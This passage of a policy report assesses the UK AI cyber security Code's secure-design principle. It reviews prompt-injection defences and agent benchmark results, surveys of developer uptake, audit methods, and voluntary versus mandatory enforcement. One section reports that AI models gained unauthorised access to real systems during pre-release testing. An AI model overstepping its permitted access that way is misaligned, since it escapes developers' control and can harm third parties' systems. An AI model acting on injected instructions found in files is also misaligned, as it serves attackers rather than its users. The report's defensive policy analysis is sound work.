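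Part of that drop in task completion should shrink as models improve. GPT-4o sometimes mixed up the names of the containers, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. But many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy exists to prevent, and a better model won't remove that conflict. The biggest losses came in banking and Slack, where over 40% of the tasks required the agent to choose its next step from what it had read.

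In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 34 could not handle tasks in which the user authorises the agent to act on what it reads. They also tested eight defences, and none was at once highly trustworthy, useful and fast. Some defences that control an agent's actions used up to three times the normal amount of computation.

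### Designing early or repairing later

A developer could reasonably object that customers won't buy an agent that fails half its tasks, and the AgentDojo results support this for general-purpose agents. The usual reply, also found in the Guidelines, is that building security in early avoids a costlier redesign later, but there is less evidence for this. Wang and colleagues found that seven of the 41 defences, including the two-model kind, need large changes to an agent's structure, which would presumably be cheaper before launch. But 22 of the 41 plug in from outside, so a firm can add them later. None of these studies measured the cost of a late redesign.

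The FIDES results give the reply some indirect support. Adding policy checks to an ordinary agent cut its average to 42%, while the agent designed around the checks averaged 50%. The advantage was uneven, though, and the ordinary agent with checks did much better in travel.

David C argues for acting early by pointing to the history of SQL injection. Websites came to depend on databases before most of their developers had dealt with the flaw, and a decade of break-ins followed before safer defaults became normal. He fears the same pattern as companies add language models to most of their software. The parallel supports early action, although SQL injection at least had a complete fix that developers could adopt late.

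How much usefulness a firm has to give up depends mainly on how broad the task is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expected, without measuring it, that their designs would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because strangers' emails should rarely decide which actions it takes. FIDES, however, lost 16 percentage points on the office tasks. For a narrower system the loss can be close to zero. The council's email sorter never needs to send a message or follow instructions in an attachment, so its designer can block both without making it any worse at sorting.

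## Whether developers follow the principle

DSIT has published three relevant surveys, but none measured how many developers follow Principle 2. They measured other things that are easy to mistake for it. A firm may know of the Code, say it follows the Code, have the documents the Code calls for, or run a system that resists attack, and any of these can be true without the others.

| What may be true of a firm | What would show it | What would remain unknown |
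|---|---|---|
| It knows of the Code | Staff name the Code, unprompted, when an interviewer asks what guidance they use | Whether the firm changed anything |
| It says that it follows the Code | A public statement that names the system, the version of the Code and any "should" provisions the firm skips | Whether the statement is true |
| It has the documents | An outsider reads the risk assessment, audit trail and supplier checks, and confirms their dates | Whether the system matches the documents |
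| Its system resists attack | Skilled testers attack the finished system and record how often they succeed and what they can reach | Whether the system would resist a new kind of attack |

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 17% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, the UK government's certificate for basic security, and 5% said they adhered to it. But 24% reported having controls in all five areas it covers, so some businesses were doing roughly what the scheme asks without having heard of it. Of the businesses that recalled some government guidance on cyber security, 46% had done nothing in response, while 38% had made at least one change.

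### Before the Code

The baseline comes from DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024). IFF Research conducted the survey in January and February 2024 through telephone interviews with 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Of the 239 already using AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, 40% had some and 13% were unsure. DSIT's consultation paper reported that most of the 350 expected no particular security features from AI companies or were unsure. Only 2% mentioned protection against hacking.

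IFF asked the 150 firms that had or planned AI-specific practices to describe them, and 29% could not. The most common answers were firewalls (27%) and keeping personal data from third parties (19%). IFF lists no answers about threat modelling or limits on the AI's own permissions, both of which are central to secure design.

The survey sampled businesses that adopt AI, not the companies that make the models. Among those already using AI, 38% used ChatGPT, and most firms had bought their AI ready-made. A few were Developers in the Code's sense because they had built AI themselves. For example, about 20 of the 94 firms using machine learning had developed it in-house. Firms that built their own AI were neither more nor less likely than the rest to have AI-specific practices. The share with such practices was lower among firms that bought off the shelf (31%). It was higher (63%) among those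 that paid someone else to develop a system, perhaps because commissioning a system makes a firm write down what it wants, but only 35 firms had done this.

The survey contains very little about whether systems resisted attack. Of the firms that had outsourced development, 81% said they had found no vulnerability and suffered no breach, but IFF did not ask how thoroughly they had looked.

Security practices among AI users as a whole may have been worse than these figures suggest. IFF deliberately interviewed more large and medium-sized firms than a representative sample would include, and DSIT did not weight the results to correct for this. The firms were also unusually careful about security in general. In the past year, 59% had carried out a cyber security risk assessment, compared with 29% in the national survey for 2023.

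### Surveys since the Code

Ipsos carried out the latest national survey between August and December 2025, after DSIT had published the Code. It was the first edition with a section on AI. Of 2,112 businesses, 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these businesses, 24% had security practices for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year and 31% had no plans to do so.

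The 40% figure from 2024 covers only firms already using AI, while the later 24% figure also covers firms that were still considering it. This wider group made up 31% of all businesses, so the firms with practices were about 7% of all businesses. If all of them were already using AI, they would make up at most about 35% of the 21% of businesses that had adopted it, which is still below 40%. But IFF surveyed larger firms, which probably raised its figure, so the surveys can't show whether practices became more or less common.

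DSIT also found that 22% of businesses had heard of the related code on software security and 16% had heard of the one on cyber governance, but it didn't ask about the AI code. The survey gives some indication of how firms might handle provision 2.7, on checking external providers. Only 15% of all businesses had formally reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers, though 48% of large ones had. Unless firms check AI suppliers much more strictly than other suppliers, many System Operators probably fall short of 2.7.

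The most encouraging figures come from companies that sell AI security services. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026). Of these companies, 92% knew of the Code. Half named it without being prompted as guidance they used, which is better evidence than a yes to a direct question. But knowing about such documents is part of these companies' business, and only 16% said they referred to the Code when dealing with clients. Those who knew of the Code or the European standard expected it to have a moderate influence on their work, 6.1 out of 10 on average. Some doubted that the Code contained anything new.

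Of these companies, 78% offered at least one service with a main aim of helping customers evaluate threats and manage risks to AI systems. A developer that wants help with secure design can therefore find it, but the survey doesn't show how many developers buy it.

In its 2024 consultation paper, DSIT said that it intended to monitor uptake of the Code and whether the Code had the desired effects. These surveys provide only a small part of that information. A proper measure would require asking a sample of developers separate questions about each provision, such as whether they had assessed the permissions of their most recent system, and checking some of the answers.

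### How someone could check

ETSI launched EN 304 223 in January 2026 while TS 104 216, its document on evaluating systems against the standard, was "currently in development", according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without an agreed method, certifiers have to devise their own and could reach different verdicts on the same system. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative on AI standards, expects EN 304 223 to make audit evidence easier to produce, and it lists conformity assessment among the ways to encourage adoption.

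Several provisions would be fairly easy to check even now. Suppose an assessor visits a firm that runs a customer chatbot. For provision 2.1, the assessor can compare the date of the risk assessment with the date when programmers started work. For 2.3, the assessor can pick one of last month's answers and ask which model, instructions and documents produced it. For 2.6, the firm can list the chatbot's permissions and say what would stop working without each one. The chatbot shouldn't have a permission if everything would still work without it.

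Provision 2.2 is much harder to check, because "withstand" has no defined level and a clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems. If testers try 100 prompt injections, each with an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all of them fail. The testers would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed. Even then, they would have tested only the kinds of attack they thought of.

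Principle 9 of the Code requires security testing and recommends independent testers. The draft also recommended red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. DSIT cut back that part after some respondents called it too prescriptive and noted that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. This left firms freer to decide how rigorously to test.

### Legal force in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a European standard gains legal weight when the European Commission lists it in the Official Journal as supporting particular requirements of the Act. The authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets those requirements. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), gives "None" under directives or regulations. This suggests that the standard had not been listed in this way when Estonia adopted it, although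 a national catalogue isn't conclusive.

The AI Act sets its own cyber security requirements for high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. A company could use EN 304 223 to organise its work on these requirements, but couldn't assume that following the standard would satisfy them. A contract can require a supplier to follow the standard, whatever the standard's status under the Act.

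### A test case from 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached real systems during safety testing.

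Provision 2.6 would have required a developer following the Code to cut some connections of this kind beforehand, but probably not all of them. Anthropic's test environment was online by mistake, so the test can't have needed internet access. But an evaluation of how well a model uses real websites does need it. In that case, 2.6 requires the developer to assess the risk and grant only the access the test needs, perhaps by letting the model read pages but not submit forms.

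It is less certain that the Code applies to these incidents, because it concerns attacks on AI systems and here the models themselves caused the problems. Read literally, Provision 2.6 does cover them, since it limits permissions whatever the reason for their misuse. But a developer that reads the Code as protection against outsiders might assess only what an attacker could make the model do, and overlook what the model might do on its own.

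The Code seems to cover internal testing. DSIT said in its consultation that an organisation creating an AI system for its own use counts as a Developer. The research exemption is for academics whose systems nobody will deploy, which doesn't describe a company testing a model before release. A research model that a company never releases is a less clear case, though the exemption doesn't mention companies.

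Principle 6, on infrastructure, may fit the July case better than Principle 2. It requires dedicated development environments, and the draft specifically required a segregated one for research. The case also shows the limits of checking documents. A firm could have a well-written plan for an isolated test environment and still leave it connected to the internet, which an assessor would discover only by testing the connection from inside.

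### Voluntary or mandatory

In 2024 DSIT asked whether people agreed with its plan for a voluntary code that would become the basis of a global standard. Of 116 respondents, 80% agreed, 11% disagreed and 9% didn't know. Of the 13 or so who disagreed, some wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once, while others saw no need for a new standard.

DSIT replied that it would focus on the global standard because so many respondents supported its approach. This is a weak answer to those who wanted mandatory rules. The question combined the voluntary code with the standard, so respondents who liked the standard but wanted a compulsory code could not say so separately. Some respondents also wanted mandatory requirements later, which is consistent with supporting DSIT's plan. The 80% therefore supported starting with a voluntary code, but not necessarily keeping it voluntary.

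Some voluntary schemes have spread. DSIT said in 2024 that all major app store operators were implementing its voluntary code on app security and privacy, but there are only a few such operators, whereas the AI code applies to any shop that builds its own chatbot. Cyber Essentials is a better comparison. The share of large businesses adhering to it rose from 21% to 35% in a year, and the share requiring it from suppliers rose from 10% to 26%. In interviews for DSIT, some organisations said that clients were asking for the certificate or that insurance would cost far more without it. But even with a recognised certificate that buyers can ask for, only 5% of all businesses adhere to Cyber Essentials.

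Compliance with parts of a mandatory code would be hard to check. A regulator could hardly fine a firm for failing to "withstand" attacks when nobody has defined how much protection is enough. It could more easily enforce the provisions on records and permissions, because an inspector can see whether an audit trail exists or a chatbot has access it doesn't need. Cost could be another objection, since 37% of the AI security services in DSIT's market study cost a customer £50,000 or more a year, although 35% were free.

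The government's position has shifted slightly since 2025. Pye Tait concluded in that study that incentives or "enforcement levers" aimed at technology producers and their customers could improve uptake, and DSIT says it is working on "various levers" to support adoption. Neither is a plan to make the code mandatory. About half of the AI security companies said legislation would encourage them to offer more services, but they would also profit from it.

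Binding rules are more likely for the largest developers. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised legislation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems".
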